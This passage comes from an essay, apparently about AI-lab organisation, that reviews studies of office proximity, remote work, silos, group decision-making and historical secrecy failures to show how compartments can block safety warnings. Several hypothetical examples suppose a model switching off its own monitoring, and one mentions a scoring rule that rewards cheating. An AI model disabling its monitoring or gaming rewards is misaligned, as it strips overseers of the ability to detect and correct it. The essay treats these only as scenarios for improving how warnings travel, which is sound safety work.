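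An increase of 2.2 points is modest, but the 53 percent isn't a good measure of learning, because many startups would have adopted popular tools without a neighbor's advice. The pattern of the increase is more informative, because nearness mattered only for kinds of technology with many competing products, where a neighbor's experience could help with the choice. Kitchens and other shared spaces also extended the effect over longer distances. *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary from the US economic research organization NBER, puts the increase at over 4 points for startups 21 to 30 meters apart, but only if they had a common area between them.

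As at Jussieu, proximity helped most when the parties had little in common. Among startups that differed in gender makeup, market and technology, being close raised the chance of adoption by about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the others. Startups that differed in these ways were also less likely to attend the same weekly lunch, so they relied more on happening to have nearby offices, even though they had the most to learn from each other. In an AI lab, the team training a secret model and the team that maintains the monitoring software may be in the same position.

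### When removing walls reduced contact

Taking down a lab's walls may not make its staff talk more. In *The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration*, Bernstein and Turban (2018) studied two large companies that removed walls at their headquarters to encourage conversation. Employees wore badges that recorded whom they faced and whether they were speaking, but not what they said. Bernstein and Turban counted a conversation when two or more badges faced each other within ten meters and picked up alternating speech. They also counted electronic messages using data from the companies' servers.

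At the first company, 52 people wore badges for three weeks before the redesign and three weeks afterwards, with about three months between. Their face-to-face contact fell by 72 percent, from about 5.8 hours per person per day to 1.7. They sent one another 56 percent more e-mails and 67 percent more instant messages. At the second company, the researchers followed 100 people for eight weeks before and eight weeks after. Face-to-face time fell by 67 to 71 percent, depending on the statistical model, and e-mail rose by 22 to 50 percent. Executives at the first company told the researchers that productivity had declined, by the company's confidential measures.

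Neither company had a comparison group that kept its walls, so another change at the same time could have caused the fall. But both saw almost the same fall, and the review article *The productivity tax of new office concepts* cites other studies that found less face-to-face communication in open-plan offices. Bernstein and Turban suggest that people who feel exposed withdraw from one another. A researcher with a half-formed worry about a model may want privacy before mentioning it to anyone.

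This contradicts the Allen curve less directly than it seems to, because the redesign at the second company changed how much people could see and overhear, not how far they had to walk. Neighboring desks were about two meters apart both before and after it. In the same data, two people on the same team talked for about 41 minutes more over a study period than two people on different teams, while an extra 50 meters between desks was associated with only about three and a half minutes less. The researchers assumed that each meter had the same effect, which would understate a steep fall over the first few meters. Even so, sharing a team mattered far more than sitting close together.

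### A worked example

Fewer contacts could keep a fact from someone. As an illustration, suppose n people know a fact and each independently tells a given colleague with probability p. The probability that nobody tells the colleague is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that the colleague hears it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table gives the colleague's chance of hearing the fact, assuming p is 0.2 for people who sit nearby and 0.03 for those who sit far away.

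| People who know | Close by (p = 0.2) | Far away (p = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 3 | 49% | 9% |

With ten people close by, the colleague will almost certainly hear. If the lab moves all ten away, the chance drops to about one in four, and if it also limits the secret to three people, to less than one in ten. With these numbers, moving all ten away lowers the chance more than limiting the secret to three people who stay close by. A lab that has to limit how many people know a secret might therefore lose less by keeping those few among their colleagues, as long as it allows them to talk about problems.

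Distance also delays information. If the three distant people had a new chance to mention the fact each week, it would take eight weeks before the colleague was more likely than not to have heard it, which is far too late for a warning about a model that is still running.

Real contacts are not independent. The ten people probably work together, and if one assumes that somebody else has passed on the warning, the others may assume so as well. In the extreme case, they would all speak or all stay silent, and the colleague's chance of hearing the warning would fall from 89 percent to 20, or from 26 percent to 3, the same as with a single informant. The probabilities are also generous because the Allen curve gives the chance of any technical conversation in a week, and most conversations would be about something else. But people make an effort to pass on news that seems urgent, so p could be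 much higher for an alarming discovery than for an ordinary one.

### How a compartment differs from a long corridor

Compartment rules forbid conversations that distance only makes less likely. On the flat part of the Allen curve, some pairs still talk, and if enough people know about a problem, one of them will eventually mention it to the right colleague. If everyone obeys the rules of a compartment, the probability of informal contact is zero, however many people know about the problem. The warning then has to go through a formal request or a sanitized summary. How well that works depends on the procedure and the people who run it, and studies of office layouts provide very little evidence about either. A good procedure could even work better than chance meetings in a corridor.

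Compartmentalization can also keep employees from knowing whom to ask. Researchers at Jussieu could look up what any laboratory on campus had published, yet they often overlooked possible partners until they became neighbors. An employee who sees only a meaningless codeword for a project has much less information. Old friendships also help less across compartments than across distance. Laboratories that had moved apart could keep collaborating because they were free to call each other, whereas two friends in different compartments can have lunch every day without mentioning the fault they are both trying to fix.

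Members of a compartment may also sit together, which probably improves communication within the group. Bernstein and Turban cite research, going back to the Hawthorne factory experiments of the 1920s and 1930s, in which workers separated from everyone else interacted more with one another. A team behind a locked door sits close together, shares a project and has no strangers listening. If one member notices that the model is switching off its monitoring, the rest of the team may know within the hour, sooner than if they had been scattered across an open floor. But the engineer who maintains the monitoring software might not hear about it, even if they sit ten meters away on the other side of the door.

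## What remote work and silos do to contact and group decisions

In March 2020 the pandemic sent office workers home within days, while company servers kept recording who emailed and called whom. Researchers could compare the same people's contacts before and after a sudden change, which is rarely possible in studies of office layouts. These employees were still allowed to talk to other teams, so secrecy rules did not cause any silos that formed.

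### Microsoft before and after March 2020

*The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed of these studies. It is based on anonymized records of the e-mails, calendars, instant messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States from December 2019 to June 2020.

To separate the effects of remote work from those of closed schools and general alarm, the researchers compared staff who had just left the office with the 18 percent of Microsoft's staff who had worked from home before the pandemic. They assumed that any change in the behavior of the already remote staff came from something other than remote work, and subtracted it from the change among the newly remote staff. For example, if contact with other groups fell by 5 percent among the already remote staff and by 20 percent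 among the newly remote staff, remote work would account for 15 points of the fall. The method works only if both sets of staff would have changed by the same amount without the switch to remote work, as they had before March.

*The Future of Information Work*, a later column by the researchers, gives their main estimates. In the table, a bridging tie is a contact between two working groups, which the researchers identified from actual communication, not the organization chart. A weak tie is a contact a person interacts with less often.

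| Measure | Change caused by remote work |
|---|---|
| Number of business groups a person had contacts in | −7% |
| Share of collaboration time spent with contacts in other business groups | −26% |
| Number of bridging ties | −9% |
| Share of collaboration time spent with bridging ties | −41% |
| Share of collaboration time spent with weak ties | −32% |

People kept most of their contacts in other groups but spent much less of their time with them. They could still send a clear warning to most of the same people, but they had less time for the conversations in which vague suspicions tend to come up.

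Remote work also made employees slower to add new contacts and drop old ones, while members of the same group formed more connections with each other. It reduced total hours in meetings and calls by 5 percent and increased e-mail and instant messaging. Yang and colleagues think this shift may have made complex information harder to convey.

Many of these effects came as much from a person's colleagues working remotely as from the person's own remote work. So an employee who stayed at the office would also have lost touch with other groups. Restricting one team at an AI lab might similarly change the habits of people outside it, though a study of remote work can't establish that.

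*The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration* (Holtz, 2021) excluded teams that routinely handle particularly sensitive data, the people who most resemble staff on a restricted AI project. It also excluded some senior leaders, who would receive an escalated warning. The data ended after a few months and covered contact, not what anyone learned or decided.

### Modularity across 4,361 organizations

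A fall in individual employees' outside contacts doesn't by itself show how divided the whole organization is. Network researchers measure that with modularity, written Q:

Q = Σ(e_ii − a_i²)

Here e_ii is the share of all ties that lie inside group i, and a_i is the share of all tie ends that belong to its members, where each tie has one end at each person. a_i² is the share of ties that would fall inside the group if everyone kept the same number of ties but had them with random people. Q therefore measures how much more people communicate within their groups than they would by chance.

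When two equal groups each have half of all tie ends, a_i² is 0.25 for both. If 80 percent of ties are inside the groups, each group contains 40 percent of all ties, and Q = 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.3. If 90 percent are inside, Q = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.4. Q rises by only 0.1, but the share of ties between the groups halves, from 20 percent to 10 percent.

*Dynamic Silos* (Zuzul, Pahnke et al., 2021) calculated modularity (Q) for 4,361 organizations worldwide, each with more than 2,000 e-mail accounts, using records of about 362 billion e-mails. For each month, an algorithm sorted an organization's accounts into the groups that gave the highest Q, without using the organization chart.

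In January 2020 modularity was about the same as a year earlier, but in April it was clearly higher than in April 2019. It stayed higher for the rest of the year, even after governments lifted their emergency orders. The rise followed the orders in every country and region the researchers examined, and because the orders came on different dates, a coincidence is unlikely. But Zuzul and colleagues had no comparison group of people who already worked remotely, so they couldn't separate the effects of remote work from those of the rest of the pandemic as well as the Microsoft study did.

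They also examined Microsoft, where modularity rose from 0.807 in February 2020 to 0.820 in March, an increase of 0.013. Over the same month in 2019 it had risen by 0.001. The formula for modularity allows a rough conversion of the 2020 increase into a share of e-mail. The share of e-mail inside groups is always a little higher than modularity, so at most 19.3 percent of Microsoft's e-mail passed between groups in February. If the groups' relative sizes stayed the same, that share fell by 1.3 percentage points, a drop of at least about 7 percent.

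Organizations differ by much more than this in normal times. Monthly average modularity ranged from 0.66 to 0.69 in Canada and from 0.75 to 0.77 in Germany. Zuzul and colleagues conclude that increased siloing "need not be feared", because the right level depends on an organization's strategy and how closely its units must work together. They suggest silos might even raise productivity. This is reasonable advice about efficiency, but they didn't study whether anyone missed information they needed.

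Their measure would also miss group e-mails, one of the best ways to spread a warning, because they dropped every e-mail with more than four recipients to filter out company-wide announcements. A lab could therefore score as more siloed even as its staff sent more alerts to mailing lists that covered every team.

One of the seven Microsoft units in the study became less siloed in March 2020. It included the strategy and operations staff who ran the company's control center during the crisis. The unit's employees reduced contact within their own group and kept or formed contacts with others. This is a single unit, and the researchers inferred the reason from its role. But every unit was going through the same pandemic, and this one probably differed because talking to other groups had become its employees' job. If so, a lab could offset some of the effect of silos by making someone responsible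 for collecting and passing on warnings.

The two Microsoft studies seem to conflict about stability. Yang and colleagues found that people changed their contacts less, while Zuzul and colleagues found that group membership changed more. Both could be right, because the algorithm may move people to a different group after a small change in their e-mail.

### Weak ties at MIT

At MIT, remote work mainly affected the formation of new ties. Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, studied the e-mail of 2,834 faculty members and postdocs over 18 months, starting in late December 2019. They counted a tie between two people as weak if the two e-mailed each other but had no e-mail contact in common. Such a tie may be the only short route for news between two circles of colleagues.

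MIT halted in-person research on March 23, 2020. The number of weak ties on a typical weekday immediately fell by 6.2 percent, and the number of new weak ties fell by 38.7 percent, or about 38 a day. By July 2021, remote work had led to an estimated loss of about 5,000 weak ties, or 1.8 per person. The estimate of the total loss of new ties over that longer period was too uncertain to rule out no loss.

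They then sorted the new ties by the distance between people's campus offices. New ties clearly declined among researchers in different laboratories less than 150 meters apart. Those farther apart showed no significant decline, presumably because they had rarely met by chance before, as the Allen curve predicts. Within laboratories, new weak ties increased, perhaps because people began to email about small matters they used to settle in person.

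The number of e-mail connections between research units didn't fall significantly, which is some evidence that remote work didn't seal units off from one another. Weak ties partly recovered when MIT reopened in September 2021, with many laboratories allowing people on site at most three days a week.

When separated teams stop forming new ties, the damage builds slowly. In the first month, people can still turn to everyone they already know. After two years of hiring and reorganization, many of those acquaintances have left or changed jobs, and newer employees never knew them. Soon after separating two teams, a lab could check whether warnings still get through and get a reassuring answer that would no longer hold later.

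Labs have little evidence on how to repair such ties. In *The Future of Information Work*, the Microsoft researchers suggest online drop-in rooms and time set aside for meeting people in other groups, but they knew of no strong causal studies of whether these measures work.

### Feedback within teams and breakthrough ideas

Distance also affects how often people correct one another's work. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) studied software engineers at a Fortune 500 company from 2019 to 2024. They compared teams that had sat together with teams already spread across sites, both when the offices closed in 2020 and when the company ordered staff back in 2022 and 2023. Both events changed proximity more for the teams that had shared an office. Sitting near teammates increased feedback on code by 18.3 percent and improved the code's quality. Younger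 and newer engineers gained the most, while experienced engineers wrote less code.

For safety, this evidence mainly concerns catching errors within a team. A reviewer who comments on a colleague's code may spot a scoring rule that rewards cheating before anyone trains a model with it. A compartment whose members sit together could keep this benefit, but might lose some of it by admitting a single specialist at another site. In a 2023 version of the paper, Emanuel and colleagues reported that before the pandemic, having one distant teammate reduced feedback even among those who sat together.

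Research on breakthroughs is less relevant to warnings, though people often cite it in arguments about remote work. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analyzed 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents. They counted a team as remote if its members were in different cities, and a paper as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the earlier papers it built on.

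As the distance between team members grew from zero to more than 600 kilometers, the chance of a disruptive result fell from 28 to 22 percent for papers and from 67 to 55 percent for patents. Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for field, period, team size and other differences, including who the authors were. Papers then had a 20.4 percent chance of being disruptive if the team was in one city and 19.5 percent if it was remote. For patents, the chances were 58.2 and 56.5 percent.

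*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) points to a different conclusion about recent years, using citations to over ten million research teams from 1961 to 2020. According to *Disrupting science*, a VoxEU column on the research, remote collaboration had a negative effect on breakthroughs over the whole period, but the effect reversed after 2010, probably because the technology improved. Frey worked on both studies, so the conflicting results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

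Researchers also dispute how to measure disruption. For their measure, Lin and colleagues drew on a 2019 paper which found that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop existing ideas. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues the opposite. It concerns team size, not the distance between members, but it is a reason for caution about small differences in disruption scores.

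Lin and colleagues collected statements of who had done what for 89,575 papers. When two authors worked in the same city, a large gap in their citation counts barely affected whether they had conceived the research together. In remote teams, the chance that they had done so was 33 percent if their citation counts were equal and 23 percent if one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. If the same holds at an AI lab, a junior researcher at another site has less chance to question the design of an experiment before it starts than one who works alongside senior colleagues.

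### Why a group can miss what its members know

Contact alone doesn't ensure that a decision uses what people know. In experiments with "hidden profiles", each member of a group holds part of the facts, and the best choice becomes clear only when the members combine them. In the classic experiment, described in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), 228 students at an American university met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president.

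Candidate A had the most good qualities. Some groups received every fact about all three candidates. In others, each member received only part of the information, which made B look better, although the four members together still had all of it. This table shows how the researchers divided the facts in one version:

| Kind of fact | A: full profile | A: what each member saw | B: full profile | B: what each member saw |
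|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Negative | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Each member saw a different two of A's eight good qualities, so four people could quickly have reconstructed the full list. The researchers had told them that others might have facts they lacked. Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 percent chose A, compared with only 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided information. In the version in the table, discussion slightly reduced the share of individuals who preferred A, from 25 percent to 20 percent.

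Stasser and Titus give two reasons: people tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact everyone knows is more likely to come up because more people can mention it.

The second reason can mislead a group even if nobody is biased. Suppose three managers have to decide whether to start a training run. There are four reasons to go ahead and seven equally good reasons to wait. All three managers know the four reasons to go ahead and one reason to wait. The other six are divided among them, two each. So each manager knows four reasons to go ahead and three to wait, and favors going ahead.

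Suppose each manager has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any reason they know. A reason that all three know has a 66 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), while a reason that only one knows has a 30 percent chance. On average, the managers will hear 2.6 reasons to go ahead and 2.5 reasons to wait, so the two sides will sound about equally strong even though the case for waiting is much stronger.

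Compartments can make this worse. Need-to-know rules give people different facts, and if the six private reasons are also secret, nobody is allowed to mention them. The managers will then hear, on average, 2.6 reasons to go ahead and only 0.7 to wait. Lifting the rule would let them hear about 1.8 more reasons to wait, but ordinary discussion would still leave out about 4.5 of the seven.

In the example, no single reason is decisive, which is also roughly true of the experiments. But a report that a model has switched off its own monitoring would probably stop the run as soon as one person mentioned it. Hidden-profile experiments are a better guide to cases where several teams each have a weak sign of trouble, such as an odd test score, a missing log or a contractor's complaint, and the danger is clear only when someone combines them.

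In 25 of the groups that Stasser and Titus studied, three members initially preferred one candidate and the fourth preferred another. The majority's candidate won in 24 of those groups, and the lone dissenter's candidate never won. Choosing a student politician is a matter of taste, which gives the majority no special reason to give way, so a dissenter with hard evidence might do better. Even so, a lab shouldn't assume that admitting one safety researcher to a launch meeting will change the outcome.

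Later experiments have confirmed the basic result. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full facts. Groups did better when they brought up more of the information that only one member held. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Decision quality depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed, not on how much it discussed the facts everyone knew.

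Paying people to choose well doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) gave each characteristic an explicit score to reduce the role of taste, and rewarded participants for finding the best option. The groups still found it less often than if they had guessed.

All these groups could talk freely, so the experiments test how people share facts in a meeting, not what happens when they never meet. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, connects the two by varying how many members of a group already knew each other before they worked together to identify a criminal suspect. When every member had all the clues, groups of strangers did best. When members held different clues, the most successful groups were those where all the members, or all but one, knew each other. The strangers tended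 to add up their separate opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information.

This suggests another way that lost contact between teams could worsen decisions. If a lab calls an emergency meeting of people from three compartments who have never spoken to each other, they may simply vote. An emergency waiver of the secrecy rules would let them share their facts, but it wouldn't give them the familiarity that seems to help people do so.

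### What separation can improve

Constant contact also has a drawback, because people copy one another. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities. Each person made 17 attempts. Depending on the group, members saw one another's routes after every attempt, after every third attempt, or never.

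| Contact between members | Trials in which the group found the best route | Different routes tried, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Intermittent | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups in constant contact tried fewer routes and settled too early on one that was merely good. Groups with no contact explored more, but their average route was the worst because members with poor routes couldn't learn from better ones. Groups in intermittent contact got the benefits of both exploring and learning from each other. They did better than groups with no contact at finding the best route, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Even the person with the best route so far improved most when they saw the others' work after a break.

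The advantage disappeared when the researchers let participants save their best route and reload it with one click. People explored less, and all three kinds of group found the best route in 38 to 39 percent of trials. Researchers at an AI lab can nearly always return to saved work, so they may gain less from separation than the main experiment suggests.

These results concern searching for a solution, whereas a warning passes on something that one person already knows. Not telling the engineer who maintains the monitoring software about a known flaw won't help him fix it. Separation could help with finding unknown faults, though, because a second team that tests a model without seeing the first team's conclusions might look in places that the first team had dismissed. For that to make the model safer, the two teams have to compare results afterwards, as the groups with intermittent contact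 did, unlike those with no contact.

Privacy can also make people more willing to experiment. Ethan Bernstein, who worked on both the route puzzle and the study of open-plan offices, reached this conclusion at a phone factory in southern China that employed 14,000 people. Its managers had made almost everything visible, with clear lines of sight across the floor and hat colors that showed each person's role. For *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), three students worked undercover on the production lines for a month and found that workers hid what they were doing from observers, using codes and other methods that took effort. In a field experiment that followed, giving groups of workers modestly more privacy led to a significant and lasting improvement in their performance.

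Bernstein argues that privacy let workers try improvements and avoid distraction. The experiment measured output, so it provides little direct evidence about warnings. Still, it adds to the concern that people keep half-formed worries to themselves when others can watch, as they can in a compartment that logs every exchange. But more privacy would also make it easier for a team to keep quiet about an unapproved fix that had failed, and a measure of factory output wouldn't detect that silence.

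## What secrecy did to safety knowledge in other fields

The silos at Microsoft and MIT formed without any secrecy rules, but the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, had strict ones. Its scientists designed the bomb at a laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, while workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced enriched uranium for it. The Army let very little information pass between the two sites.

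### Green water at Oak Ridge

Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. If too much enriched uranium comes together in one place, a chain reaction starts by itself, and the radiation can kill anyone nearby. Water makes this much more likely because it slows neutrons, the particles that carry the reaction, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones.

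The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos in his twenties, described in *Los Alamos From Below*, a lecture he gave some thirty years later, how Oak Ridge learned that its purified uranium might explode. According to Feynman, the staff there kept failing to measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, although Los Alamos sent them instructions. Emilio Segrè, a senior physicist, insisted on going to see what they were doing wrong. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè finally got in, he saw workers wheeling along a tank of green water, which was uranium nitrate in solution. When they told him they would handle the purified uranium the same way, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

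The Army had already considered this danger. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But they didn't know that water reduced the dangerous amount, by Feynman's rough figure to less than a hundredth. So the people who decided what Oak Ridge needed to know wrongly concluded that there was nothing to pass on. They first responded to Segrè's question by saying that they should never have let any information in, because now the staff were upset.

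J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to note every place in the Oak Ridge plant where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, one Los Alamos group calculated how much uranium could safely accumulate in solution, and another, under Feynman, did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman then flew to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Two stores of uranium that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and a person responsible for only one room would have no way to tell.

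The staff could easily fix the problem by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and leaving more space between the boxes. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give them these rules without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow rules without understanding the reasons for them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

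The engineers at Oak Ridge then formed groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant. A few months later, they showed Feynman blueprints for a plant that was supposed to stay safe if any one valve stuck. He didn't recognize one of the symbols, so he pointed at it and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, expecting them to tell him it was a window. They traced the pipes through the drawings and told him he had found a problem. He had picked the valve by luck, but by then the engineers knew enough to work out what would happen if it stuck.

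This is one man's story, and he told it to entertain. *Community and Historical Society Discuss Sixth Episode of WGN's Manhattan*, in the Los Alamos Daily Post, retells it as "one reported story", but that version probably comes from Feynman too. Historical research on the project confirms that accidental chain reactions were a serious concern at the enrichment plants, but it doesn't confirm the conversations or Feynman's belief that the plant would have blown up. A burst of radiation that killed the people nearby seems more likely than an explosion, and he mentions that danger as well.

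The Manhattan Project also had 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries from January 1943 to June 1945, a rate the Nuclear Museum puts at about 62 percent below that of private industry. Workers could avoid ordinary accidents, such as falls from ladders, without knowing about the bomb, so secrecy may have done little harm to everyday safety. Knowing the physics didn't always protect people either. Shortly after the war, accidental chain reactions killed two scientists at Los Alamos, where the facts that Feynman had explained at Oak Ridge were basic knowledge.

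### What Groves's compartments protected

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, defended compartmentalization in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. He called it the heart of security and thought it also made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work.

Another of Feynman's stories is evidence against the claim about efficiency. At Los Alamos, he took over a group of young technicians who ran calculating machines and had never been told what their numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission from security for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, and they solved nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman credits the explanation. But he had also just replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising, and the group had begun to run two or three problems at once, so the explanation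 probably accounts for only part of the gain.

Oppenheimer secured much freer discussion for the scientists inside Los Alamos. At a regular colloquium, which Groves disliked, those with the right clearance could hear about problems in other divisions. Los Alamos was in effect one large compartment, closed to outsiders, and the fairly open discussion inside it was good for criticism. Feynman, who hadn't finished his doctorate when he joined the project, could tell famous physicists that their ideas wouldn't work, and Niels Bohr sought him out for that reason.

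It also gave spies a lot to steal. Two of the project's physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartments would probably have reduced what they could take, but both worked on the implosion method that set off the bomb, so they would have known some of the project's most valuable secrets even under Groves's rule.

The Army enforced its rules about conversation more carefully than it guarded its documents. Early on, Los Alamos kept secret documents in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks, and Feynman found that he could tip a cabinet over and pull the papers out from below. After the war, a colleague who was tired of walking to the guarded library kept copies of all its documents in nine filing cabinets with the same combination, which Feynman guessed. A lab that wants to prevent theft may have easier things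 to fix before it stops its engineers from talking to each other.

It's hard to say how much the explanation weakened secrecy at Oak Ridge. Physicists had published work on slow neutrons before the war, so a spy would have learned little new physics from it. But anyone who heard why the boxes had to stand apart could guess that the plant was making material for a chain reaction, which was what the Army wanted to hide.

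### A shutdown button that could raise the power

Soviet designers knew of a dangerous flaw in the RBMK, a nuclear reactor used at several of the country's power stations, for more than two years before the flaw contributed to the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The fullest official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also called INSAG-7, by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg.

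Operators control a reactor with rods that absorb neutrons, and in an emergency they drop the rods into the core to stop the reaction. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite displaced this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up for the first few seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. If nearly all of them started from the top, the emergency shutdown could itself cause a power surge.

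The table shows how far news of the reactor's faults traveled.

| When | What people learned | Who heard | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | An accident at the Leningrad plant was due to the reactor's design | A ministry commission, but not those in charge of running RBMK plants | The commission asked for studies of a faster shutdown system; the plants got one only after Chernobyl |
| Late 1983 | Tests at the new Ignalina plant and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4 revealed the rod flaw | The teams starting up the reactors, the chief designer and the supervising scientists | The teams proposed new rods and limits on raising the old ones; nobody carried out either proposal |
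| 1984 | The chief designer planned to limit how many rods could be fully raised | Other organizations and all RBMK plants | The limit never came into force |

At Leningrad, the knowledge never reached the people who ran the plants. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, an explanation that Shteynberg's commission found unconvincing. In 1984 the news reached the plants, but no one added it to the operating procedures. The IAEA advisers write that "apparently the matter was forgotten", and that many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

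Chernobyl's operators were required to keep a reserve equivalent to at least 15 control rods in the core and to shut the reactor down if the reserve fell to that level. But they thought the reserve was for keeping the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown might not work if the reserve was too small. They also couldn't easily check the reserve, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result.

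During a test on the night of April 25–26, 1986, the operators let the reserve fall well below the limit and raised almost all the rods. When one of them pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The advisers think the rods were probably decisive, though they aren't certain what started the surge. They still blame the operators for changing the test as they went along. But Feynman's argument to the colonel applies here too, because the operators knew the rule but not the reason for it, and they broke it when it got in the way of finishing the test.

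It is less clear that secrecy was to blame. The advisers point to poor communication between designers and operators and to unclear responsibility, and they don't identify a secrecy rule that stopped the 1984 warning. Officials withheld the true cause of the Leningrad accident, but it is uncertain whether they did so for security, to protect reputations or out of habit. The failure after 1983 looks more like neglect. Shteynberg's commission calculated that the designer's notice would have allowed a reserve of only three to five rods, so even obeying it might not have been enough.

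Soviet officials also kept the flaw secret after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the operators and did not mention the rods, and the international experts found their account plausible. Some analysts outside the Soviet Union then had trouble reproducing the power surge from the Soviet figures, so they looked for a missing cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. The chairman of the later commission told Nuclear Engineering International that the official who approved its work had warned him of serious political consequences. People who admit to a known flaw after a disaster also admit that they failed to fix it, so they have a reason to hide it even where no rule requires secrecy.

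### Eleven thousand secret patents

Of these cases, only patents offer enough data to measure how secrecy affected the spread of knowledge. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep secret more than 11,000 patent applications on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. These inventors couldn't publish or patent their inventions, and could go to prison for disclosing them. The government lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945.

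Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of the secret applications from the records of three agencies. He measured how much work built on these inventions by using the later patents that cited them. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and important inventions attract more citations, so a simple comparison with other patents would mislead. Gross instead relied on the date when the orders ended, because an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. He compared secret inventions with others from the same year and field, then looked at how the difference in citations changed over the war.

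Longer secrecy was associated with less later work, but only among inventors who were not wartime research contractors for the government. In these comparisons, their secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940, which had been kept secret longer. The difference appeared in patents filed three or four years after the original invention and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but didn't cause people to forget the ideas permanently.

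He detected no effect for contractors. They could ask permission to show a secret invention to reliable people who needed it, especially military suppliers. This may have kept their ideas in use, which would be encouraging for labs that want to allow exceptions. But contractors also had the government as a customer, so their inventions might have attracted follow-on work anyway.

Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. A non-contractor with half of its wartime patent applications in a field made secret was about 20 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than one with almost none made secret. Companies may have been responding to the loss of patent rights and sales rather than to a lack of information. An AI researcher whose work is compartmentalized may also lose interest in the subject, but not because of a lost patent.

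The orders seem to have done what the government wanted. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became markedly more common in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont, compared with about 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy.

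Gross measured invention, and his data don't show whether anyone was harmed because a fact was kept secret. His citations also measure the spread of knowledge only indirectly. Patent examiners added most of them, so they show that a later invention was related to an earlier one, not that its inventor had read about it. An industry can also make up for inventions that arrive a few years late, but people need warnings sooner than that.

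### The ignition switch at General Motors

A company can also lose track of a deadly fault without any security rules. In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars because the key could slip out of position during driving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. The Washington Examiner's *Highlights from General Motors investigation* reported at least 13 deaths at the time, and GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124. Many people in the company had known about problems with the ignition switch for over a decade.

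GM hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why the recall took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the Senate what the different people involved had known:

- One engineer had approved a switch that was far below GM's own specification. In 2006 he approved a stronger one but kept the same part number, so nobody else could see that the part had changed.
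- The engineers who looked into the stalling in 2004 and 2005 knew that the key could slip. They didn't know that this turned off the airbags, so they didn't treat it as a safety problem, and committees debated whether a repair was worth the cost.
- From 2007, other staff knew that airbags were failing in crashes, but didn't connect this with the switch.

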